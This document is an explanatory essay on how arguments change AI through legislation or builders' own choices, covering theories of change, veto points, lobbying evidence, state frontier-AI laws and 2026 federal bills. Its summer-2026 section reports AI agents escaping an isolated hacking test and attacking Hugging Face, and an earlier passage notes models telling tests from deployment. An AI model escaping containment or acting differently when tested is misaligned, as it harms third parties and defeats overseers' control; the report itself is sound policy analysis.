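# Changing the law or changing what builders choose to make: two ways arguments shape technology

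## The two routes from an argument to a changed technology

Particular people choose the form a technology takes, within the rules that bind them. Anyone who thinks it should take a different form can try to change either the rules or those people's choices. Campaigners against smoking did both, and people worried about artificial intelligence (AI) are doing both now.

The law route influences what builders make by changing statutes, regulations, treaties or the liability that courts impose. The builder route influences builders' decisions without legal compulsion. A builder can be an engineer, a scientist, a founder or a whole company, as long as they decide what the technology will be.

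Arguments for changing the law are addressed to legislators, who vote on bills; officials, who write and enforce the detailed rules; judges, who interpret both; and voters, who choose many of the others. Judges matter even when nobody has passed a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws that lesson from the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released one of the first internet worms in 1988. Where formal rules are missing or unclear, courts do much of the oversight by applying existing tort, criminal and contract law.

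The audience on the builder route is engineers, founders, boards, customers and investors, who either decide what to build or have something the deciders need. Scarce engineers have a lot of leverage, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a guide for people considering advocacy as a career. Its main example is a 2018 letter signed by more than 3,000 Google employees, which it credits with halting the company's use of AI for military targeting. It also reports that Google has since announced full cooperation with the US government on "all lawful purposes", so the win seems to have been temporary.

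### Frontier developers and their promises

An advocate could use either route to demand that people outside an AI company test each new model before the company releases it. A model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT. The tests look for abilities that could do serious damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own testing could not rule that ability out, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts guided.

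The companies that matter most for this demand are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models handle a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, and few organisations can afford to build them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, asks applicants to prove that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale (*Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025).

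A fair working estimate is that there are between five and twenty frontier developers, depending on where one draws the line. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That list extends well beyond the companies at the front of the field. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a scorecard from an advocacy group, singles out five companies for their updated safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

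In Seoul, the companies signed a voluntary public commitment to publish safety frameworks. No law required them to make or keep it. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of the content consists of if-then rules, such as tightening security or restricting the release if a model turns out to have a certain ability. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them. Publication is no longer purely voluntary everywhere, because California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.

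A framework does not have to include outside testing. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits, but says the five companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

### Writing the argument as a chain

The demand "Outsiders should test models" leaves out how making it would lead to safer models. A theory of change supplies this by stating the causal chain from an action to its intended result, with the assumption behind each link.

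The idea comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Carol Weiss used the example of a job-training scheme that teaches disadvantaged young people skills so that they can find work. She broke this plan into more than a dozen steps. Young people have to hear of the scheme, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to be good. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. The scheme also makes a bigger assumption, that these young people are out of work because they lack skills and work habits, when the cause might be a shortage of jobs or child care.

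Weiss thought that the number of weak links helped to explain why such schemes achieve so little. In the best cases, employment was perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than among others. One celebrated programme in San Diego had about 6 percent more of its participants in work after two years than a comparison group, and some of that gap had faded after five. More generally, if a plan has six links and each has an independent four-in-five chance of holding, the plan works about one time in four.

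People writing a theory of change usually state the long-term goal first and then map backward to what must happen before it, as the Center for Human Environments' *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (2003) describe. For outside testing, the goal is that no developer releases a dangerous model without noticing the danger and dealing with it. Before that can happen, the developer must act on a bad test result. Before that, the testers must find the problem, which requires access to the model. Both routes share these steps but differ in why a developer would give outsiders access at all.

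Read forwards, the law route looks like this:

1. Advocates persuade a legislator to sponsor a bill that requires outside testing. This assumes that some legislator thinks the issue worth scarce time.
2. The legislature passes the bill and the governor or president signs it. This assumes that the testing clause survives the bargaining.
3. Officials settle who counts as an outside tester and what the tests must cover. This assumes that they know enough to write rules that make sense for the next model as well as the last one.
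4. Developers hand over their models before release. This assumes that somebody would notice a breach and that the penalty would cost more than the delay.
5. The testers find a dangerous ability if the model has one. This assumes that the tests work.
6. The developer fixes the model or holds it back. This assumes that the law attaches some consequence to a bad result.

And the builder route:

1. Advocates reach someone with a say over releases, perhaps a head of safety, a board member or a large customer. This assumes that this person can in fact shift the decision.
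2. The company agrees to outside testing. This assumes that it expects to gain more in trust, staff or sales than it loses in time and secrecy.
3. The company gives the testers enough access and enough days, release after release. This assumes that the promise survives a rival's launch.
4. The testers find a dangerous ability if the model has one. This assumes, again, that the tests work.
5. The company fixes the model or holds it back. This assumes that it will bear the cost of heeding a result that nobody can force it to heed.
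6. Other developers copy the practice. This assumes that they feel similar pressures.

California shows how the second link of the law route can fail. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing before release. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, its sponsors had dropped a requirement for third-party audits to keep the bill advancing. Both requirements were similar to the demand in the example, though not identical, and neither became law. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit new models for testing before deployment.

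Both routes assume that the tests work, and that assumption is shaky. The *International AI Safety Report* says that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. An advocate who switches routes because one legislature is hostile will still face this problem.

### Four constraints on a builder

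Law is one of several constraints on behaviour. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) identified four in *The Law of the Horse*. Law threatens punishment after the fact. Norms do too, but the community imposes it, and people also absorb norms and police themselves. Markets constrain through price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it or have made it, and in computing it is the code. Unlike law and norms, it constrains people at the moment they act, as a brick wall does when it blocks their way.

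Law can also work through the other three, as Lessig showed with the example of smoking. A government can act directly by banning smoking in certain places. It can also act on the market by taxing cigarettes, on norms by paying for advertisements that make smoking look bad, or on the product's architecture by limiting the nicotine in a cigarette.

Both routes act on a frontier developer through these four constraints. The law route changes the law, which can affect the developer directly or through another constraint. A tax on untested models would work through price, but it belongs to the law route because its advocates would first have to win over a legislature. The builder route uses the other three constraints and needs no statute. Researchers who would be ashamed to release an untested model create a norm, and hospitals that refuse to buy one create market pressure. A secure facility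 where testers can examine a model without being able to copy it changes the architecture and makes it easier for the developer to agree to the test.

Whichever constraint changes what the developer builds, the resulting design constrains everyone else as architecture. A model built not to explain how to culture a pathogen constrains even users who have never heard of the law or norm behind the refusal. That is why Lessig argued in *Code* that people who want to regulate cyberspace, or to keep regulation out of it, have to watch technologists as well as legislators.

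The number of companies building a technology also affects how well a law can change it. To keep children away from pornography online, Lessig imagined a statute requiring every browser to include a mode that tells websites the user is a minor. He thought it feasible partly because two companies made 90 percent of browsers and so could not evade the law. He called the change trivial to implement, but this was never tested. Frontier AI development is similarly concentrated, but some developers publish the trained model itself for anyone to download, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model or stop a user from removing its safeguards.

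### When to press

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Control becomes harder because firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if it waits for proof, the harm may arrive first.

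The dilemma affects the two routes at different times. A legislator who hears the case for outside testing before anything has gone wrong has only forecasts to go on, and opponents will point that out. After a visible harm, the evidence is better and voters are paying attention, but by then the industry has money and customers to defend. A builder can act early on much less evidence. A few people can decide to let testers in, and changing a product while it is new disappoints few people. The builder may also see the evidence first, because worrying test results appear on its own computers, though it has commercial reasons to keep them private. So the builder route has its best chance early. The law route often has to wait for evidence, but its advocates need to prepare before the evidence arrives. Much of the coalition and drafting behind California's vetoed bill was reused for the one that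 passed.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, suggests that the dilemma is less binding than its starkest wording implies. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, so regulation roughly caught up. The article adds that catching up counts as success only where the environment can withstand the damage in the meantime. Control also worked well for nuclear power and civil aviation, where relatively few competent organisations ran the systems and engineers could build in many layers of protection. It worked worst for newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and hard to define.

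Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into that sorting. Its capabilities are about as diffuse as any technology's, which makes knowledge harder to get, but it has few leading developers, just as there are few reactor operators. That makes control easier, at least until open-weight models spread the capabilities more widely.

Collingridge's remedies, as Genus and Stirling describe them, include keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. By that standard, it is better to ask early on for a testing requirement that officials can revise every year than for a detailed rule about how to build a model.

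### Putting the links together

To compare a law with a promise, or a strong bill with a weak one, it helps to multiply four things:

> expected effect = probability that the argument wins × coverage × compliance × risk reduction where complied with

The probability that the argument wins is the chance that the law passes or the company agrees. Coverage is the share of relevant builders that the law, norm or pledge applies to. Compliance is how fully those builders do what it says. Risk reduction where complied with is how much of the danger goes away when a builder complies. For outside testing, this depends on whether the tests catch anything and whether anyone acts on the results.

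Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, and if any factor is zero, so is the result. The Seoul pledge gives a rough example of compliance. It eventually applied to twenty companies, and twelve companies have published a framework. If all twelve are signatories, compliance is 60 percent on the crudest measure. The measure is crude because a company can publish a framework that includes no outside testing.

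Raising one factor can also lower the other. The sponsors of SB 53 made the bill more likely to pass, but reduced the benefits of passing it, when they dropped third-party audits and limited it to the largest companies. An advocate can easily make the mistake of multiplying the weaker bill's chance of passing by the original's benefits when every draft has the same name. How much coverage the bill lost by narrowing its scope depends on the harm. If only the most capable models pose a danger, the largest companies may be nearly all the builders who matter.

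The formula misleads for weakest-builder risk, a harm that one careless builder can cause whatever the others do. It assumes that danger is spread evenly, so that reaching nine builders in ten secures nine-tenths of the available benefit. If the tenth releases a model that can explain to a stranger how to make a pathogen, the other nine builders' test results protect very few people. The companies most willing to accept outside testing are also likely to be the more careful ones, so a voluntary scheme could score well on the formula and still miss the builder that matters most.

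## How an argument becomes a law

The first factor in that formula, the probability that the argument wins, is hard to judge on the law route because so many people can stop a proposal. Advocates need legislators' attention, a workable draft and a sponsor. Then committees have to release the bill, both chambers have to pass it, and the governor or president has to sign it. Even then, opponents can still ask a judge to strike the law down.

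A veto point is a stage at which somebody can stop a proposal. Some of those in the US Congress are especially hard to get past. A bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, because 41 senators can refuse to end the debate. If the president vetoes the bill, it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law.

### Six stages at 70 percent

Suppose a bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, then a signature, then a court challenge. Suppose also that it has a 70 percent chance at each of these six stages, which most lobbyists would be glad of. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming a lasting law is

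> 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent. Making one of the stages a certainty raises this only to 17 percent, so an advocate who spends everything on winning over one committee buys very little.

The same public mood and the same party leaders affect most of the stages, so the stages are not really independent. Suppose half of all years are good for the bill, with a 95 percent chance at each stage, and half are bad, with a 45 percent chance. The average chance per stage is still 70 percent, but the bill now gets through all six stages 74 percent of the time in good years and less than 1 percent of the time in bad ones, or about 37 percent overall. That is about three times the chance if the stages were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the good years.

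Opponents need to block a bill only once, and if they lose in the legislature they can put all their resources into lobbying the governor. NDTV Profit pointed out in its report on the 2026 elections to Congress that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a federal bill much more easily than advocates can pass one. So a stage-by-stage estimate of a bill's chances can be too high if it ignores where the opposition will go next.

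Advocates can improve their odds by weakening the bill, as the sponsors of California's SB 53 did, or by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed a little under half the time. Later attempts may have better odds, since advocates can reuse the coalition and text from the first and know which objections defeated it.

### Problems, proposals and politics

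The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some years are better than others for turning an argument into law. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he spent four years interviewing people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that three mostly separate streams of activity run through government.

The first stream consists of problems. Many conditions are bad without anyone thinking the government should act on them. Officials come to see a condition as a problem when a statistic changes, when people complain about an existing programme, or when a disaster or scandal occurs, which political scientists call a focusing event.

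The second stream consists of proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities, legislative offices and pressure groups suggest, criticise and recombine ideas, often for years before anyone important is interested. The ideas that last tend to look technically workable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them.

The third stream is politics: the national mood, election results, changes of administration and the balance of organised interests. Politics changes on its own schedule, so a new majority can take office in a year when little has gone wrong, or a president can refuse to sign a new law even after a disaster.

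A policy window opens when the three come together for a short time. Somebody still has to join them, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They have usually had their solution for a long time and have been looking for a problem to attach it to. In the outside-testing example, someone should have settled who counts as a tester, what access the tester gets and what follows a bad result before the window opens. A group that starts drafting the day after a disaster will probably finish after attention has moved on.

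Kingdon's account is better at explaining past laws than predicting new ones. Once a law has passed, one can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political mood that preceded it. But the account gives no way to measure how open a policy window is or how long it will stay open. It does help an advocate ask which of the three elements is missing and decide what is worth doing this year.

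### Does lobbying change what lawmakers do?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which people were lobbying the US government. The lobbying failed to change policy on about 60 percent of them. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Money may still matter. Well-funded groups often have other well-funded groups against them or on their side, so the totals are a poor guide to who will win. Richer groups may also have won the earlier fights that shaped existing policy. And because the groups chose which issues to fight, the study can't show what would have happened to the same bill with half the budget. It does show fairly clearly that the status quo has a strong advantage over anyone who needs a new law.

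Experiments can separate the effect of an argument from other influences, at least for small questions. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two with Brazilian local governments, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would help children in their own municipality. They could then give up some of the lottery tickets they had been given to see what a trial had found, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and did so more when the study was larger, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

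The second experiment measured what mayors did, using 1,818 mayors who were attending a convention in Brasília. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute presentation of studies showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes work, and 37.9 percent came. The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the control group 32 percent were, and attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Averaged over everyone invited, the increase was a little under 4 points, or about 33 more municipalities sending the letters.

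This is about as strong as evidence gets that an argument can change a policy, but the conditions were also about as easy as they get. The letters were cheap and simple, and no industry was paying to stop them. A Brazilian mayor can also adopt them more or less alone, so the experiment tested persuasion where almost nobody else could block the policy. Hjort and colleagues say they don't know whether information would be enough for more difficult and expensive policies. The mayors also heard about randomised trials from an organisation they trusted, whereas nobody can show a legislator a randomised trial in which outside testing prevented a catastrophe.

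Legislators are harder to study because there are fewer of them and they talk to each other, but several researchers have randomised which ones hear from a campaign. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) found that an email campaign had a substantial effect on how New Hampshire legislators voted on a smoke-free workplace bill. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to telephone some legislators about an anti-bullying bill. Their *Call Your Legislator* (2015) estimated that the calls raised support for the bill by about 12 percentage points. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 New Mexicans about a spending proposal and sent half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Their *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) found that those legislators were much more likely to vote as their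 constituents wanted.

But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found null effects in all four of the experiments they report in *The Limits of Lobbying: Null Effects from Four Field Experiments in Two State Legislatures*. Journals have tended to prefer positive findings, so these four results probably deserve more weight than a simple count of papers would give them. One possible explanation for the difference is that the successful experiments mostly told legislators something about their own voters, which a visit from an advocate with a good case may not do. None of these experiments dealt with a bill that rich companies were fighting, so their effects may not carry over to one that would regulate frontier developers.

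A British climate campaign provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Since spring 2026, volunteers have been showing a 50-minute film about climate and nature in their communities, and the campaign asks members of parliament (MPs) to sign a call for a televised government briefing. According to CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), each additional screening in a constituency was associated with 17 percent higher odds that its MP would sign in any given week, and five screenings with roughly double the odds. But the researchers didn't decide where the screenings took place, and volunteers probably organise more of them where people already care about these issues and have elected an MP who does too. Signing a call is also politically much easier for an MP than voting for a bill that someone powerful opposes.

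### Which AI harms make people act

If legislators respond to their voters, it matters what gets voters to contact them. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to measure this for AI. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilisation gap" in which most people tell pollsters they are worried about AI but few act on it. The lab planned to show people messages about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance and extinction, and to record what they said they would do and whether they signed a petition.

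The randomised, preregistered trial ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Human extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder who argues that campaigners should lead with other harms. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100, while job losses scored 58 and damage to relationships 38. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

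The index seems to score the messages relative to one another, since the leading harm sits at exactly 100. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act, and the gap in actual behaviour could be much smaller than the gap in scores. The petition is better evidence than the stated intentions, but signing something at the end of a survey takes seconds. The funding proposal listed the risk that messages which work in an experiment won't work outside one.

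*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test with 1,063 respondents. Existential risk also came last in that test, in every demographic group, while the messages about jobs and about children did best. The two studies' rankings therefore match at the bottom but less closely at the top.

It may still be worth talking to legislators about extinction. An MP with half an hour and a briefing paper has more time and information than someone reading a paragraph in a survey. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk among legislators, says more than 100 UK parliamentarians from several parties support its calls for stronger safeguards, as IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports. But the count is ControlAI's own, and Britain still has no law on frontier models.

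A bigger difficulty with choosing the message that mobilises the most people is that they may push for a different law. Somebody who writes to a legislator about a data centre's water use is asking for limits on data centres, and the legislator can satisfy them completely without requiring a test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* answers that incident reporting, audits and testing would help with many harms at once, and that a narrow scandal can lead to a broad law. Its example is the death of the British teenager Molly Russell, which was first treated as a story about one child and social media but contributed to the wide-ranging Online Safety Act. The post acknowledges that this approach is unproven for frontier AI.

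### From a veto in California to an audit law in Illinois

The first serious American attempt to regulate frontier developers failed at the fifth of the six stages above, the signature. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 over the objections of several large AI companies and some of the state's members of Congress, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for anything risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

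A vetoed bill protects no one. But when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, its supporters learned exactly whom they had to persuade and what he disliked about the bill.

Newsom also asked a group of academics to advise him, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, based his next bill, SB 53, on the same three priorities. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Rejecting it would have been awkward for him because it followed advice he had commissioned.

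New York followed California in December 2025, when its governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in early July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the act contains the first American requirement for annual independent audits of frontier developers. It passed almost unanimously with that requirement, though California's sponsors had given up audits a year earlier to keep their bill alive.

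Several things changed between the failure and the successes, and there are too few cases to separate their effects cleanly. The most visible change is that the later bills demanded less. SB 1047 would have required safety testing before release, while the three laws that passed mainly make developers disclose what they are doing and, in Illinois, let auditors check it. The governor's objections were also known by then, and an expert report had turned them into something like drafting instructions. Models had also become more capable over another year, which made the problem easier to believe in.

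The Illinois result suggests that precedent matters too. A company that already writes safety reports for California loses little when a second state requires much the same, so it has less reason to oppose the law. Legislators can also point out that similar laws have not caused disaster elsewhere. If this is right, a weak first law may be valuable beyond its own effects, because it makes the next one easier to pass. But three states have now acted, and none of them requires an outsider to test a model before its release, which was the original demand in this example.

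As a rough illustration, suppose SB 1047 had a 30 percent chance of becoming law and SB 53 had an 80 percent chance. SB 53 then had the higher expected benefit if it delivered more than three-eighths of what SB 1047 would have. Whether it does depends on what the law changes inside companies, which can't be judged from the vote count.

All three laws still face the last stage. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws, but a presidential order of December 2025 later created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over them. The dispute over federal preemption, which means a national law overriding state laws, will decide how much the three laws achieve.

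### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. The attack had nearly all the features of a focusing event: a named victim, a culprit that admitted it, and behaviour previously dismissed as science fiction. Representative Jay Obernolte had already introduced a bill on frontier developers in June, but Congress had still passed no frontier safety law by early December. The attack can't explain the state laws either, because Illinois had signed the last of them before it became public. So far, the attack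 seems to have affected Congress's agenda. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects the next Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity "in light of recent AI agent-enabled cyber breaches", and lists several proposals aimed at agents that hack.

The politics stream changed in November, when Americans elected a new Congress. Two networks of super PACs had spent the year trying to influence the result. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants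 stricter rules.

By a simple count of winning candidates, Leading the Future did better. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the group's 48 candidates for Congress (85 percent) were elected, on spending of at least $54 million. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 percent) won.

These percentages are almost useless for judging what the money did. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. A group that funds 48 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning without its money can expect about 43 winners, even if its advertisements persuade nobody. A group that backs only underdogs could lose most of its races and still have changed several results. Measuring the effect would require comparing each candidate with a similar one who got no money, and nobody has done that for 2026.

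The groups' own choices make the comparison even harder. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reviewed federal spending records in late October and found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most had gone to primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one race in New York.

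In that race, Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. He lost even though Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent less, at more than $8.1 million, against him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future presumably also wanted to frighten other politicians, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. In policy terms, the group may have replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

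Its largest bet on a close race in November failed more clearly. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a heavily Republican state, but Republicans did badly nearly everywhere that night, so even her loss isn't clear evidence that the money backfired.

A tracker run by the writer Molly White puts total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan reports, while the networks' figures add up to about $117 million. Part of the gap probably comes from races outside Congress. In Florida, for example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor but then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

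The spending also caused problems for the donors. After the Bores race, so many OpenAI employees objected that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In this case, the builder route affected people who were paying to influence the law.

Voters may have changed the odds more than either network did. In an exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This fits the message tests quite well, because people acted on something physical and nearby. Although they mostly voted to restrict buildings, a legislator who saw these results has reason to want their name on some AI bill.

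### Where the federal bills stand

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the election gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House against 173, and 56 in the Senate against 44. This removes some obstacles to a law, but not the two largest, the Senate filibuster and the president's veto. Even if every Senate Democrat votes for a bill, it needs four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry down, and overriding his veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and around 30 House Republicans. So a frontier safety law in the next two years needs either Trump's signature or many Republicans to vote against him.

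Many proposals have been drafted. The table shows the main ones on frontier models and AI agents, mostly as Crowell & Moring described them on 18 November. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Obernolte (Republican), with 11 co-sponsors across the parties | Require audits, safety assessments and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced June 2026; Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) is rewriting it |
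| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat) | Set up a process, led by NIST, to test and verify models | Part of a framework from July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
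| Human Control Over AI Act | Rep. Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place | Khanna plans to introduce it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking | Proposed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Rep. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Have NIST write security standards for organisations that use AI agents | Proposed |

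The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act come closest to what someone who wants outsiders to test models would want. The FRONTIER Act is the more serious candidate to become law because it has had supporters in both parties. But Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models. These changes might keep Democrats united but lose the Republican votes the bill needs in the Senate.

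Bills that have not passed when a new Congress starts in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The texts and coalitions, which are most of what took time to build, will remain, but the committee stage will have to start over. It isn't certain which committees will be in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take the subject away from them.

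One AI measure had a faster way through Congress, which passes a defence bill every year. A provision attached to that bill avoids most of the separate votes at which opponents could stop it. In autumn 2026 a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset drew attention to sales of AI chips to China. Legislators already had several bills on the subject. By 1 December they were circulating revised versions to attach to the defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House had spoken in favour of including chip restrictions. This closely fits Kingdon's account, since a problem, finished drafts and a deadline arrived together. The frontier safety bills had a problem and finished drafts by September, but no deadline.

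AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, legislators had not agreed on which ideas should go into a frontier safety law, whether it should override state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states kept passing laws. Her assessment seems fair for two of Kingdon's three streams, but the third still depends on the White House.

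## How a law changes what is built

After a bill gets past every veto point, it still has to change a decision inside a company. Statutes do this in several ways, which impose quite different requirements on the builder.

Some laws require or ban a specific feature. US rules have required seat belts in new cars since 1968, so carmakers fit them. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, so builders who want European customers leave them out. Officials can usually check easily whether builders comply with a rule like this. But the legislature has chosen the technique as well as the goal, and that technique may soon be the wrong one.

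A performance standard sets the result and leaves the method to the builder, so it works only if someone can measure the result. If a law limits how many grams of carbon monoxide a car may emit per mile, the manufacturer's engineers look for the cheapest way to meet the limit, and a supplier who finds a cheaper one can sell it to manufacturers.

Under liability law, builders choose their own designs but must pay if someone gets hurt. A company that expects lawsuits will spend on precautions until another dollar spent would save less than a dollar in expected damages. This incentive weakens when victims can't prove who harmed them, or when the damage would exceed everything the company owns. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, even if it causes a $500 billion disaster.

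Disclosure laws only require builders to describe their products, but builders often change a product before they have to describe it. When the US required food labels to list trans fats from 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes. A frontier developer that must publish its test results has a reason to run tests it would be embarrassed to have skipped, but also a reason to describe them vaguely. An audit requirement addresses the vagueness by having an outsider compare the published document with what the company does, so the company has to keep records that the outsider can follow.

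Under licensing, the builder can't sell a product until an official approves it. Drug companies therefore plan their trials around the regulator's questions and drop products that are unlikely to pass. Licensing gives officials the most control, but it is slow and favours companies with enough money to wait.

The demand for outside testing fits several of these. A law could make developers disclose whether outsiders tested a model, require audits, or block the release until the testers are satisfied. Each would require something different of the developer, so an advocate who asks for "a testing law" still has to decide which requirement to ask for.

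### When it pays to comply

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh the gain from breaking a law against the chance and size of the punishment. Applied to a company, this gives a simple condition. It complies when

> cost of complying < probability of being caught × (fine + other losses)

Take an invented developer, Halden AI, with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year. The AI Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Halden's maximum is therefore €600 million. Suppose that proper testing would cost it €20 million in fees and staff and €100 million in sales lost to delay, and that getting caught would cost it another €200 million in customers and lawsuits. Complying costs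 €120 million and getting caught costs €800 million, so the answer depends on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Expected loss from breaking the law | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €40 million | Break it |
| 15% | €120 million | No difference |
| 30% | €240 million | Comply |
| 80% | €640 million | Comply |

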